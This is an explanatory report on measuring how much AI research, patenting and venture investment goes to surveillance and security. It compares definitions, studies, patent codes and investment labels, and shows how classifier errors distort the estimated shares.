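# How Much AI Investment and Deployment Goes to Surveillance and Security: The Data and Their Reliability

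## What does "the share of AI that goes to surveillance and security" mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a family of computing techniques with many uses. Hospitals use it to read scans, banks use it to look for fraud, and police forces use it to compare faces in camera footage with photographs of suspects. The way AI activity divides among its uses is called its application mix, and surveillance and security form one part of it. Researchers have tried to estimate the size of that part from research papers, patents, investment databases, government contracts, trade data and lists of systems in use. The same facts can produce a small share or a large one unless four things are defined: what counts as surveillance or security (the numerator), what counts as AI (the denominator), what to add up (the unit), and at which point between research and deployment to measure it (the stage).

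### What counts as surveillance, and what counts as AI

Surveillance AI, the narrow category, is AI used to identify, track or profile people. Police facial recognition is the standard case, but a shop that checks customers' faces against a list of known thieves is also using surveillance AI. The sociologist David Lyon's 2007 definition of surveillance, which the Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology describes as particularly influential, is similar: "focused, systematic and routine attention to personal details" for purposes such as influence or protection. Security AI, the broad category, includes surveillance AI and other policing, border, cybersecurity and defence uses. A program that detects malicious software is security AI, though it need not watch anyone. The broad share can therefore be high in a country that spends heavily on its army, regardless of how much its government watches its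 own population.

Even within surveillance, researchers draw the boundary in quite different places. Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues (2023), in *The Surveillance AI Pipeline*, start from a very wide definition, on which surveillance is the gathering of, or attention to, any data that one can connect to other people. That arguably covers the pedestrian detector in a car. Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham (2022), in *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations*, work instead from a list of six research tasks in computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images and video:

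- recognising faces
- recognising the same person on different cameras
- recognising actions
- recognising emotions
- counting crowds
- detecting attempts to fool a face recognition system

They leave out the tracking of vehicles, although a car's movements usually reveal its driver's. They also leave out image denoising, because it improves ordinary photographs as well as surveillance footage, and even the phrase "video surveillance", because it doesn't refer to a particular research task. They call the result conservative.

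The Carnegie Endowment (2019), an American think tank, chose an intermediate definition for its global index of AI surveillance. The index covers facial recognition, "smart policing" and the platforms that cities buy to manage their streets and public safety, but it omits technologies that merely make such systems possible. All of these boundaries are defensible, since a short list of tasks misses general methods that improve face matching, while a wide definition includes much that few people would call surveillance.

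The denominator, AI as a whole, is no easier to define. In *AI Definitions Affect Policymaking*, Murdick, Dunham and Melot (2020) compared three ways of identifying AI articles in the scholarly literature: a search for more than a hundred keywords and patterns, a method from the publisher Elsevier that uses machine learning to weight its keywords, and a language model trained on the subject tags researchers put on their own preprints. All three methods agreed on fewer than one in five of the articles that at least one of them picked. Lawmakers face the same difficulty. Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time AI 2026* (2026), a handbook on definitions of AI in law and policy, warns that small changes in wording can alter what a definition covers.

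Published figures for AI investment are also hard to compare. *Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence* (Fonteneau, Mollins and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), points out that some figures are actual spending while others are budget allocations, soft commitments or political plans that run for several years. Some cover only research and development, and others include military AI. Dividing a figure that includes defence by a total that excludes it does not give a true share, and the result could in principle exceed 100%. The OECD paper's own measure is deliberately wide. It treats AI as a technology for the whole economy, so it includes part of the pay of academic teachers and part of what firms spend on telecommunications equipment. The same surveillance budget will look much smaller against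 that total than against venture capital alone.

Many studies avoid the problem by choosing a smaller denominator, which tends to raise the share. Acharya and colleagues estimate that computer vision makes up roughly a third of published AI research. If all surveillance work were in computer vision, its share of all AI papers would be about a third of its share of computer vision papers. (Some of it is elsewhere, such as software that recognises people by their voices.) Counting only government AI also raises the share, because policing, border control and defence are mostly government work, while advertising and entertainment hardly appear. General-purpose AI, meaning models and computing infrastructure that companies sell for many uses, belongs in the full denominator, but nobody can directly tell how much of it belongs in the numerator, and this limits what any share can mean.

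### What to add up, and at which stage

Suppose a government has signed ten contracts for AI. Nine are for $1 million each and have nothing to do with surveillance; the tenth, for $11 million, pays for face matching in railway stations. Surveillance is 10% of the contracts and 55% of the money. If the stations' cameras scan two million people and the other nine systems serve six million others, it is 25% of the people affected. All three figures come from one formula:

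share = (sum of the weights of the surveillance records) / (sum of the weights of all records)

Each record's weight is one for a count of documents, deals or systems, its dollar value for a share of money, and the number of people it affects for a share of people affected. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, similarly weight each post at the image-sharing company Pinterest by its views, since users may see one forbidden picture many times and never see another.

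Weights of this kind are often impossible to get. The Carnegie Endowment index records only whether a country has AI surveillance and of which types, so a country with a handful of cameras counts the same as one with a national network. Its author, Steven Feldstein, chose not to score countries by degree because he judged the evidence too thin to do so without adding his own bias. He was well aware that the index therefore misses differences in scale. In a reply printed in the trade publication IPVM's *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper*, he contrasted a few standalone cameras in a police department, which reveal little, with a thousand facial recognition cameras across a capital city that feed a security operations centre.

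The stage at which AI is counted matters at least as much as the unit, as an invented face-matching program called Twinlook shows. Twinlook begins as a university paper on comparing images, tested on birds, cars and faces. An analyst who sorts papers by task files it under image retrieval, so it adds nothing to surveillance. A company then patents a version, and its lawyers list "security monitoring" among a dozen possible uses, so anyone who searches patents for surveillance words counts it in full. The company raises $30 million. Because its first customers were shops, the staff of an investment database record the whole sum under "retail software". Next, a city police force buys Twinlook from a reseller as one module in a five-year "video management" contract worth up to $8 million. The city has so far legally committed $1 million, which American budget officials call an obligation. An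 analyst could defensibly enter $8 million, $1 million or nothing. A ministry abroad licenses and downloads the program, and customs officers record no export because nothing physical crosses a border. Finally, the police station publishes a list of its AI systems with two entries, Twinlook and a program that transcribes interviews. By that count, half of the station's AI is surveillance, whether officers run a search twice a year or scan everyone who walks past.

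Labels account for only part of these differences. The share at each stage is also measured against a different total, because most papers never lead to a product, many products never attract venture capital, and governments buy only some of what is on sale. The stages are years apart, too. Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, noted that the AI then affecting society had been in research and development for well over a decade, so this year's contracts may reflect the papers of ten years ago more than this year's. A low share in research and a high share in contracts can therefore both be correct.

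The right combination depends on who will use it. People who want to forecast misuse look at the early stages, hoping for a warning before anyone deploys a system. Whittlestone and Clark suggest that governments follow public research on tasks such as recognising the same pedestrian on different cameras. Officials who set export policy need to know which firms supply which governments, which they cannot learn from a count of papers. People who set research priorities would naturally look at papers and patents, and Kalluri and colleagues hope that their account of how papers lead to patents will prompt researchers to reshape the field's agenda.

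### Errors in sorting the records

Once all four things are fixed, analysts still have to sort the records. There are usually far too many to read, so they use a classifier, which may be a list of keywords or a trained model. Its recall is the fraction of surveillance records that it flags. Its precision is the fraction of flagged records that actually concern surveillance. Its false-positive rate is the fraction of records that don't concern surveillance that it flags anyway.

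Take 1,000 records, of which 50 truly concern surveillance, and a classifier with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. Most people would call that a good classifier. On average it produces the following result:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly surveillance | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Everything else | 47.5 | 902.5 | 950 |
| All records | 92.5 | 907.5 | 1,000 |

Counting the flagged records gives a share of 9.25%, when the true share is 5%. Precision is 45 out of 92.5, or just under 49%, so more than half of the records flagged as surveillance are false positives. This happens because there are so many more non-surveillance records that wrongly flagging 5% of them produces more flags than correctly flagging 90% of the surveillance records.

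If the analyst knows the two error rates, the mistake is easy to undo. The measured share consists of the true cases that the classifier catches and the other cases that it wrongly flags:

measured share = recall × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (measured share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

and in the example (0.0925 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.05, as it should. Epidemiologists know this as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a paper of 1978 on screening tests for disease. Computer scientists who work on text use the same correction. They also treat the estimation of a category's share as a task separate from classifying each item, because simply counting a classifier's labels, according to *LeQua@CLEF2022* (2021), usually estimates the share poorly. A classifier can even get the share exactly right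 while it misjudges individual records, provided that it wrongly flags as many as it misses.

Error does the most damage when the category is small. Here is the same classifier on collections with different true shares:

| True share | Measured share | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.85% | 15% |
| 5% | 9.25% | 49% |
| 20% | 22% | 82% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 95% |

The measured share is slightly too low when the true share is one half, but nearly six times too high when the true share is 1%. Dobi and colleagues express the relative error as roughly the false-positive rate divided by the true share, minus a small term for missed cases. There can be no more missed cases than true cases, but false positives can outnumber true cases many times over. Precision also changes from row to row even though the classifier stays the same, so a precision measured on one collection may not hold for another.

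The false-positive rate also distorts comparisons because it sets a minimum for every measured share. If one country's true share is 2% and another's is 4%, this classifier gives 6.7% and 8.4%, so the second share appears only about a quarter larger when it is actually double.

Analysts estimate the error rates from a hand-labelled sample, which is often small. Suppose the sample contains 200 records unrelated to surveillance and the classifier wrongly flags ten of them. The best estimate of the false-positive rate is 5%, but anything from about 2% to 8% is plausible. With everything else in the formula unchanged, the corrected share is 8.2% if the false-positive rate is 2%, and 1.5% if it is 8%. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example of the same problem. The correction lowered a measured HIV infection rate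 from 5.3% to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate itself. The false-positive rate in that example was estimated from 32 people.

The formula is also unreliable when recall is barely higher than the false-positive rate. The classifier then hardly distinguishes surveillance from anything else, and the denominator is so close to zero that small changes in the inputs change the result greatly. When the measured share is lower than the assumed false-positive rate, the corrected share is negative. Some researchers then set it to zero, as in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), but a negative share may also mean that the error rates do not fit the data. Edwards and colleagues stress that the rates must hold for the records under study as well as for the labelled sample. Rates from English-language research abstracts may well not hold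 for patents, which are written in a different style, and are even less likely to hold for Chinese procurement notices, in which government bodies invite bids or announce who has won a contract.

The correction also assumes a definition of surveillance, because someone has to decide which 50 of the 1,000 records count as surveillance before recall can be calculated. If one person labels a sample using a list of six tasks and another labels the same sample using a definition that covers all data about persons, they will get different error rates and different "true" shares, even if both do the arithmetic correctly.

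## What do research papers and patents show?

Two studies of computer vision research report very different figures for surveillance. Acharya and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reported in 2022 that about one computer vision paper in eighteen concerned the visual surveillance of people. Kalluri and colleagues, in a study released as a preprint in 2023 and published in *Nature* in 2025, reported that nine papers in ten extract data about humans. Much of the difference arises because the two groups looked for different things in different sets of papers.

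### Two ways of counting

Acharya and colleagues started with a merged collection of more than 100 million publications from six academic databases. They used one language model to identify computer vision papers and another to extract research tasks from the titles and abstracts. They chose their six surveillance tasks from the most common and fastest-growing ones, then gathered synonyms until, after three rounds, they found no new ones. The final list has 39 terms, and they counted a paper as surveillance research if the model tagged it with any of them. From 2015 to 2019, they found about 14,000 surveillance papers out of roughly 260,000 computer vision papers, or 5.5%. The share hardly changed over the five years. In 2019 it ranged from 4% in the United States and the European Union to between 7% and 8% in India, Southeast Asia and the Middle East, with China at 6%.

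To check a doubtful term, they read its entry on Papers With Code, a website that sorts AI research by task, or the ten most cited papers that used it. They dropped "spoofing attacks" after finding that it often meant fake fingerprints. Such checks improve the list, but they don't give an error rate for the papers. When only 5.5% of papers are flagged, a false-positive rate of 2% would account for about a third of them. The list also includes the broad term "person detection", so a paper on spotting pedestrians from a car could count. The model must also have missed some papers, because it processed only English titles and abstracts.

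Kalluri and colleagues collected papers from 1990 to 2020 from a single conference, the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR), which is the most influential in the field. They also collected the patents that cite those papers, using a set of citation links with a precision of over 99% and a recall of 78%. The corpus has more than 19,000 papers and more than 23,000 patents. The team made two separate measurements on it that are easy to confuse.

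The 90% figure comes from a reading of 100 pairs of documents, each consisting of a CVPR paper and a patent that cites it. The team drew ten pairs at random for each year from 2010. Six people from different disciplines read the documents line by line, including the figures, and recorded the most specific kind of human data each one dealt with. Half of the documents had more than one coder, and those coders discussed them until they agreed.

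| Most specific target | Papers | Patents |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the body, mostly faces | 35% | 27% |
| Whole bodies | 36% | 38% |
| Human spaces, such as homes, offices and streets | 18% | 16% |
| Other traces of people, such as their preferences | 1% | 5% |
| **All human data** | **90%** | **86%** |
| Unspecified "images" or "objects" | 9% | 13% |
| Non-human data only | 1% | 1% |

The preprint also gives 90% for the papers and patents together, though its own counts total 176 out of 200, or 88%. Nature Asia's press release (2025) on the published version gives separate figures for papers and patents.

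The second measurement is automatic and covers the whole corpus. The team searched each patent for 57 "surveillance indicator words" and called it a surveillance patent if it contained at least one. They counted a paper as used in surveillance if at least one surveillance patent cited it. The fivefold rise between the 1990s and the 2010s, which the press release also reports, comes from this word search, not from the hand-coded sample.

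The 90% figure comes from a sample of 100 papers, so its standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03, or three percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, calculated by Wilson's method, which suits proportions near 100%, runs from about 83% to 94% for the papers and from about 78% to 91% for the patents. The four-point gap between papers and patents could therefore easily be chance. These intervals cover only sampling error. Other coders might have judged the same papers differently, and the result applies only to CVPR papers that at least one patent cites.

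### Why the figures are so far apart

Papers that patents cite are an unusual group. Inventors cite work that has commercial uses, and surveillance is a commercial use, so this choice of papers could well raise the share. Suppose that 5.5% of all computer vision papers are surveillance research in CSET's sense, and that such papers are *k* times as likely as others to end up in a sample like the one Kalluri and colleagues drew. Then

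share in the sample = 5.5*k* / (5.5*k* + 94.5)

The share rises to 10% if *k* is 2, 23% if *k* is 5 and 37% if *k* is 10. To reach 90%, *k* would have to be about 155. Nobody has measured *k*, but 155 is hard to believe. Even if patents cited every surveillance paper, they would have to cite fewer than 1% of the others. They plainly cite more than that, since Kalluri and colleagues found that many of the largest subfields among the cited papers, such as computer graphics, have no explicit connection with people. Selection might explain 10, 20 or even 30 percentage points of the gap, but most of it must come from the definitions and from how closely each group read.

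A longer list of surveillance terms would not close this gap. When Acharya and colleagues added general phrases such as "video surveillance" and "public safety", the share stayed below 7%. The share is much higher only when papers are counted by whether their method takes in data about people, rather than by whether they address a surveillance task. In the hand-coded sample, 90 papers took in such data. Of these, 18 dealt with spaces such as homes and roads, and 36 with whole bodies, often of people walking or shopping. Another 35 dealt with faces and other body parts. This group comes closest to what most people mean by surveillance technology, but it also includes sensors that check an authorised person's face at login.

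Close reading also finds things that a search of abstracts cannot. One paper in the sample improves object classification and never mentions humans in its text, but its first figure, in tiny type, lists "person", "people" and "person sitting" among the objects.

Researchers could measure how much each cause contributes by having the same readers code every paper in a sample under both definitions. The sample could be a few hundred CVPR papers, half with citing patents and half without. This would take far less work than either original study.

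### Which definition is better?

The CSET study contains the best argument for the wide definition. Acharya and colleagues describe the most cited 2019 paper on person re-identification, the task of recognising the same individual on different cameras. The paper tracked people across six cameras in a supermarket, and most of its progress came from general techniques for training neural networks. A count by task would normally leave out research on those techniques, even though that research makes surveillance more powerful.

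The field's vocabulary is another reason to look beyond task names. In 404 Media's *How the Surveillance AI Pipeline Literally Objectifies Human Beings*, two of the co-authors, Pratyusha Ria Kalluri and Myra Cheng, explain that computer vision researchers routinely say "object" when they mean, or include, a person. A patent in their sample refers to "objects such as people and vehicles". Kalluri and colleagues also draw on surveillance studies, a branch of social science, to argue that people who know someone could be watching them may become afraid and censor themselves, so a technology that makes watching possible can do harm before anyone switches it on.

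The wide definition excludes almost nothing. Only one paper in the sample dealt solely with non-human data. Because the definition covers about 90% of the field, it doesn't separate work on police cameras from work on driverless cars. That share also has little room to rise, so it can't reflect rapid growth in surveillance research. For example, Acharya and colleagues found that papers on person re-identification rose from 150 a year in 2015 to almost 600 in 2019, and that 56% of those from the whole period came from China.

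The narrow definition is therefore better for estimating the application mix, although 5.5% is probably a little low. The 90% figure is an estimate of the share of the field's most influential, patent-cited work that handles data about people and so could help someone watch them.

The studies also rank countries differently. Acharya and colleagues found that China published over a third of both computer vision and surveillance papers, and that its share of surveillance papers grew from 36% in 2015 to 42% in 2019. Kalluri and colleagues put the United States first by a wide margin, with China second, and Trinity College Dublin, where co-author Abeba Birhane works, lists Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon University and MIT as the top three institutions. These results are compatible because the first study counted all English-language papers from the late 2010s, when Chinese output grew fast. The second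 used three decades of papers from one selective conference, which gives more weight to older American work.

Surveillance accounts for 6% of Chinese computer vision papers, which is close to the world average, so China's large total does not mean that its computer vision researchers unusually favor surveillance. But computer vision makes up 39% of Chinese AI research, against 30% worldwide. Multiplying the shares suggests that visual surveillance accounts for about 2.3% of Chinese AI papers and 1.7% of AI papers worldwide. The difference comes almost entirely from computer vision's larger share of Chinese AI research.

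### What lies behind the fivefold rise

The fivefold rise reflects growth in both the number of CVPR papers cited by patents and the share of those papers used in surveillance. In the 1990s, 664 papers had at least one citing patent, and 50% of them counted as used in surveillance. In the 2010s, 2,327 papers had one, and 79% counted. (Each decade covers eight years of papers, because the conference skipped two years in the 1990s and the team left out the most recent papers, which patents had not had time to cite.) The number of papers used in surveillance therefore rose from about 330 to about 1,840, a factor of 5.5. The surveillance share grew by a factor of 1.6 and the number of papers with citing patents by a factor of 3.5, so the count would have more than tripled even if the share had stayed at 50%.

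Even the increase in the share is uncertain because of how the team defined it. A paper qualifies if any patent citing it contains any of the 57 words. Just under half of the patents in the corpus, about 11,000 out of 23,000, contain at least one. If each patent had the same independent chance of containing one, a paper with one citing patent would qualify 48% of the time, a paper with two 73% of the time, and a paper with three 86%. The share of papers can therefore be much higher than the share of patents, and it will rise if papers attract more patents each, even if the share of patents containing these words stays the same.

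Some of the 57 words on the list, such as "surveillance", "prison" and "license plate", are good indicators. Others, such as "hand", "face", "office", "security", "recommend" and "ad", are more ambiguous. A plain word search would match "on the other hand" or "the front face of the housing", both of which are ordinary language in a patent. Kalluri and colleagues tested each word by reading ten randomly chosen patents that contained it, and they discarded unreliable words such as "store", which usually referred to computer memory. But a word that passed all ten checks could still be misleading in about a quarter of its uses, and with 57 words on the list, a long patent has many chances to contain one. The team regards its counts as lower bounds because it could search only the abstract of some patents. This accounts for patents the search missed, but not for those it flagged by mistake.

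The titles of the computer vision papers are better evidence of a real shift, because they don't depend on patents. Words such as "shape", "edge" and "surfaces" were typical of the 1990s, while "semantic", "action" and "person" were typical of the 2010s. The field did turn towards people, but it is harder to tell from a word count how far it turned towards surveillance.

### How patent offices sort inventions

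Patent analysts can use labels that papers lack. Examiners give each application codes for its technical features, so that later examiners can find it. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) maintains the International Patent Classification, which more than 100 patent offices use, according to *WIPO Technology Trends 2019* (WIPO, 2019). The American and European offices jointly run a more detailed version, the Cooperative Patent Classification, with around 250,000 codes. China's office also uses it, and Japan's has its own system. When an inventor applies for a patent on the same invention in several countries, the applications form a patent family, which WIPO counts once.

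Four codes are especially relevant to surveillance:

| Code | What it covers | What else can fall under it |
|---|---|---|
| G06V 40/16 | Recognising human faces in images | Phone unlocking, photo filters |
| G06V 20/52 | Surveillance or monitoring of activities in a scene | Counting shoppers, noticing that a patient has fallen |
| H04N 7/18 | Closed-circuit television, meaning video that nobody broadcasts | Factory inspection cameras, cameras on vehicles |
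| G08B 13/196 | Burglar and intruder alarms that use television cameras | Camera mounts and casings |

The alarm code shows why an analyst can't count every patent under such headings as surveillance AI. Its subdivisions, listed on the patent website TREA, include tracking a target's movement and recognising behaviour that indicates theft, both natural uses of AI. They also include the construction and casing of surveillance cameras, which involve no AI. To find surveillance AI, an analyst has to select patents that carry one of these codes and also count as AI by some other test.

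The codes also provide little information about customers, since a method for matching faces falls under the same heading whether a police force or a phone maker buys it. One patent can have many codes, so the shares of patents under different codes can add up to far more than 100%.

### Finding the AI patents

The method used to identify AI patents greatly changes the result. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence as a General Purpose Technology with Patent Data* (Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues, 2022) applied four methods to US patents granted between 1990 and 2019. These were a text search for AI terms, a search for patents that cite AI research, WIPO's combination of codes and keywords, and a machine-learning model built by the US patent office. The last column below is an invented illustration, which assumes that there are 10,000 surveillance patents and that every method finds all of them.

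| Method | AI patents found | Surveillance share if 10,000 concern it |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 67,187 | 14.9% |
| WIPO's codes and keywords | 158,652 | 6.3% |
| Citations of AI research | 178,004 | 5.6% |
| US patent office model | 595,047 | 1.7% |

The same 10,000 patents make up nearly nine times as large a share of AI patents by the first method as by the last. Only 1.36% of the patents found by at least one of the four methods were found by all four. The keyword and WIPO methods show AI patenting speeding up in recent years, while the other two show it slowing down. Surveillance could therefore appear to rise or fall as a share of AI patents, depending on the method, even if the number of surveillance patents didn't change.

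Keyword searches are easy to inspect and repeat, but they miss inventors who use other words. Trained models can recognise an AI invention from its context, though it is harder to see why they flagged it. The patent office trained its model on patents that were almost certainly AI and on others that were almost certainly not, because they had no citation or family links to the first set and generally had different codes. The training data therefore included few borderline cases. Pairolero, Giczy and colleagues (2025), in *The artificial intelligence patent dataset (AIPD) 2023 update*, tried to fix this by adding hand-labelled borderline patents and a language model trained on patent text. The new dataset covers 15.4 million US patents and published applications.

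The team compared the old and new models on 1,000 documents and hand-labelled 229 cases where they disagreed. On those cases, the new model had a precision of 68% and a recall of 79%, against 50% and 21% for the old one. These are the hardest documents, so the figures don't give the error rates for the whole dataset. They do show that it is still hard to decide what counts as AI. For machine learning alone, the models disagreed on 70% of the documents that either flagged.

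Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Patents in the United States and China*, judge the patent office's earlier model much more harshly, giving it a precision of 40.5% and a recall of 37.5%. Their own classifier, trained on the office's labelled examples, scores 97.0% and 91.3%. But they tested it on examples from the same two sets, in which the non-AI patents were chosen because they are far from AI. Those are easy to tell from AI patents, so a high score gives little assurance about the patents in between. In support of their classifier, they also find that patents it alone flags are closer, in their citations and vocabulary, to undisputed AI patents than those that only the patent office flags. The classifier finds AI in about 11% of US patents granted since 1976 and 12% of Chinese patents granted since 2010.

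Neither dataset can give a surveillance share by itself. The patent office sorts AI into eight technical components: machine learning, vision, speech, language, planning, knowledge processing, evolutionary computation and hardware. These components aren't divided by use, so vision includes both face recognition and weld inspection. An analyst would have to combine the vision component with the codes for surveillance or with a second classifier. *A Global Dataset Mapping the AI Innovation from Academic Research to Industrial Patents* (2025) describes a two-step search of nearly 100 million patent records. The search first divides the records roughly using a table of codes and keywords, then applies language models to the titles and abstracts. An analyst could build a search for surveillance in the same way, as long as people checked a random sample of what it accepted and rejected.

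### The security share of AI patents

WIPO comes closest to an official breakdown by use. It found 339,828 AI patent families up to early 2018 and sorted them into 20 application fields, including security. The text of its report doesn't give a total for security, but other figures in it set limits. The four largest fields are telecommunications, transport, life and medical sciences, and personal devices. Security must be smaller than personal devices, the smallest of the four, which accounts for 17% of the 209,910 families that name any field, or about 36,000. It must include at least the 17,235 families that mention both security and computer vision in WIPO's cross-tabulation. Security's share of all AI families is therefore between about 5% and 10.5%.

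WIPO's security category is broader than surveillance in some ways and narrower in others. It covers authentication, cryptography, cybersecurity and privacy, as well as a subcategory called "anomaly detection/surveillance". But WIPO treats biometrics, which means recognizing people by their faces or other bodily features, as a technical function of computer vision, so a patent on face matching may not appear under security. Driver and vehicle recognition goes under transport, smart cities go under networks, and military uses have their own field.

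The fields also overlap. Of the patent families that name a field, 71% name at least two, partly because inventors, like Twinlook's lawyers, have good reason to list every use they can think of. The remaining 38% of AI families name no field, and some of those may well end up in surveillance products. Anyone who wants to define the categories differently can start from WIPO's *PATENTSCOPE Artificial Intelligence Index*, which gives the key phrases and codes for each category and lets readers run the searches with one click.

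In WIPO's count, about a tenth of computer vision patent families mention security. That share is much closer to CSET's 5.5% of computer vision papers than to the 86% of patents that Kalluri and colleagues found to extract human data. WIPO and CSET both sort documents by a stated task or field, but they draw their categories so differently that the similarity between their figures is only suggestive.

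### Why a patent is weak evidence of use

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention, but doesn't require the owner to make it. Companies file patents to block competitors, to have something to trade in licensing disputes, or to impress investors, and many of those patents never lead to a product. Many applications never become patents, because the patent office rejects them or the applicant gives up. WIPO's patent families include these failed applications, and the US patent office's dataset contains published applications as well as granted patents.

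The link from papers to patents is even weaker. Kalluri and colleagues call a paper "used in" a surveillance patent when the patent cites it, but the inventor may have built on the paper or only mentioned it in passing. Patents describe earlier technical work so that an examiner can judge what is new, and they cite some papers to show how the invention differs from them.

Patent counts are hard to compare between countries because filing practices differ. Fang and colleagues found that a few large companies, such as IBM, Microsoft, Google and Amazon, dominate American AI patenting, while universities and state-owned enterprises file a much larger share of China's patents. According to WIPO, 17 of the 20 leading academic holders of AI patents were Chinese, and leading universities mostly file first in their own country. For years, Chinese local governments also subsidized patents, which encouraged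 people to file inventions of little value. Fang and colleagues found that private firms in China are more likely to cite patents from universities and the state sector than patents from other private firms, which is some evidence that Chinese university patents contribute to later inventions. Even so, a university and a camera manufacturer with the same number of patents probably don't account for the same number of cameras.

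Papers and patents also miss technology that people do use. Companies can keep their methods as trade secrets, and military and intelligence agencies classify much of their research. The US government can order an inventor to keep a patent application secret if publication would harm national security. Companies can also buy technology instead of inventing it. WIPO notes that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had acquired 18 AI companies while its own patent filings were falling. A police force that builds a face recognition system from open-source software, rented computers and its existing cameras has no reason to file a patent.

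## What do venture funding databases show?

Venture capital is money that investors put into young private companies in exchange for part ownership. Companies usually receive it after the research and before most of their sales. Databases of these deals record dollar amounts, which papers and patents lack, and many also label each company by what its product is for. In 2025, companies under the three labels closest to security received about 4.4% of private AI investment worldwide. None of these labels measures surveillance, and the label that came closest, facial recognition, no longer appears in the best-known list.

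### From a deal to a label

The firms that run these databases first have to learn of a deal, through press releases, news stories, regulatory filings, or details sent by investors and start-ups. But private companies often have no duty to publicise a funding round, and some that do announce one keep the amount secret. Someone then has to decide whether the start-up is an AI company, usually by searching its description for certain words, and lastly how to label its product.

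The best-known breakdown by purpose is in the AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), which gets its investment figures from the data analysis company Quid. According to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), Quid takes company profiles from Capital IQ, a financial database, and fills the gaps from Crunchbase, a database with better coverage of start-ups. It then searches company descriptions and websites for "artificial intelligence", "AI", "machine learning" or "deep learning". The private investment figures include companies that match and have raised more than $1.5 million in the past ten years. Software then groups companies that describe themselves in similar language, and these groups are the basis for the report's "focus areas".

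This test depends on wording, so it can overcount or undercount AI investment. A camera maker that adds "AI-powered" to its website can have its whole funding round counted, even if most of the money pays for lenses and sales staff. A face-matching company that writes only "computer vision" may be left out.

The OECD starts with data from Preqin, a British company that has collected data on private investment since 2003. According to the OECD's methodological note, *Preqin data*, it selects AI firms using Preqin's own categories and a longer list of keywords, which includes "computer vision", "predictive analytics" and "autonomous vehicles". It then sorts Preqin's 228 industry labels into 20 groups, including "digital security" and "government, security, and defence". PitchBook, another large commercial database, divides the market partly by technology and partly by industry. The market map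 in its *Q2 2025 AI VC Trends* (2025) has segments for computer vision, healthcare, finance and transport, but none for surveillance. Twinlook, the invented face-matching program whose funding was recorded as "retail software", would be just as hard to find in any of these systems.

### The security labels in 2025

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts private AI investment in 2025 at $344.7 billion, spread over 5,505 deals. The report breaks this down into 25 focus areas, of which the most relevant are these:

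| Focus area | Investment in 2025 ($ billion) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| AI infrastructure, models, research and governance | 143.22 | 41.6% |
| Data management and processing | 31.58 | 9.2% |
| Internet of things | 14.63 | 4.2% |
| Cybersecurity and data protection | 8.42 | 2.4% |
| Defence | 5.30 | 1.5% |
| Drones | 1.42 | 0.4% |
| The other 19 areas | 104.42 | 30.3% |
| Remainder, in none of the 25 areas | 35.67 | 10.3% |

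Cybersecurity, defence and drones add up to $15.1 billion, or 4.4% of the total. Their share rises to 7.5% without the infrastructure and models category, most of which has no fixed use.

These sums assume that each company has only one focus area, but Stanford HAI doesn't say whether this is true. In the 2019 edition, Quid's map of AI start-ups gave each company one colour for one area, which suggests that the areas didn't overlap then. If they do now, the most likely overlap is military drone makers counted under both defence and drones. Even if every dollar in the drone category were also in the defence category, the combined share would only fall to 4.0%. Overlap would matter more for the last row of the table, because the remainder would be larger than $35.7 billion.

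The bigger problem is that the labels cover much besides surveillance. Most cybersecurity companies protect computers and data, and some of their products make surveillance harder. Defence includes autonomous boats, missile guidance and logistics software. Drones are used to spray crops and deliver parcels as well as to film crowds. Surveillance products could also easily sit under other headings: networked cameras under the internet of things, software that combines police records under data management, and shoplifter detection under retail. The 4.4% is a rough figure for security AI in the broad sense, with some of it missing. The share for surveillance AI alone could be higher or lower, but probably not much higher, because a category that large would probably have its own label.

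The labels are also unstable. Ten of the 25 names changed between the 2025 and 2026 editions. The new edition dropped "manufacturing", "supply chain" and "agritech", and added "defence", "legal tech" and "AI agents". The 2025 edition gives the internet of things $0.84 billion for 2024, and the 2026 edition gives it $14.63 billion for 2025. A few giant deals could explain this seventeenfold rise, but a change in how Quid sorts companies is at least as likely. The drone figure fell from $2.58 billion to $1.42 billion between the same two editions, perhaps because some drone makers now count under defence. Only cybersecurity looks steady, with its share staying at about 2.5% while its investment more than doubled, from $3.7 billion to $8.4 billion.

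A few large deals can change all of these shares. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, raised $40 billion in one round in 2025, more than twice the combined total for the three security labels. It raised another $122 billion in the first quarter of 2026, when AI companies received 79% of venture funding worldwide, according to Ropes & Gray's *AI Quarterly Report Q1 2026* (2026), a law firm's review of the market. If that second round had closed in 2025 and nothing else had changed, the three labels' combined share would have been 3.2% instead of 4.4%.

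### What happened to the facial recognition label

AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019) listed facial recognition as a separate category and put investment in it at $4.7 billion, or 6.0% of the total. That made it third among all areas, just behind drug development and further behind autonomous vehicles. The text describes this as investment "over the last year", but the note under the chart gives the period as January 2018 to October 2019. The note must be right, because start-ups raised $40.4 billion in 2018 and $37.4 billion in 2019 up to early November, and $4.7 billion is 6.0% of the two sums together. Facial recognition companies were therefore raising about $2.6 billion a year, not the $4.7 billion that the text implies.

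Even this label only roughly matched surveillance. It presumably included companies that match faces to unlock phones or open bank accounts, and it left out software that tracks people by their cars, phones or voices.

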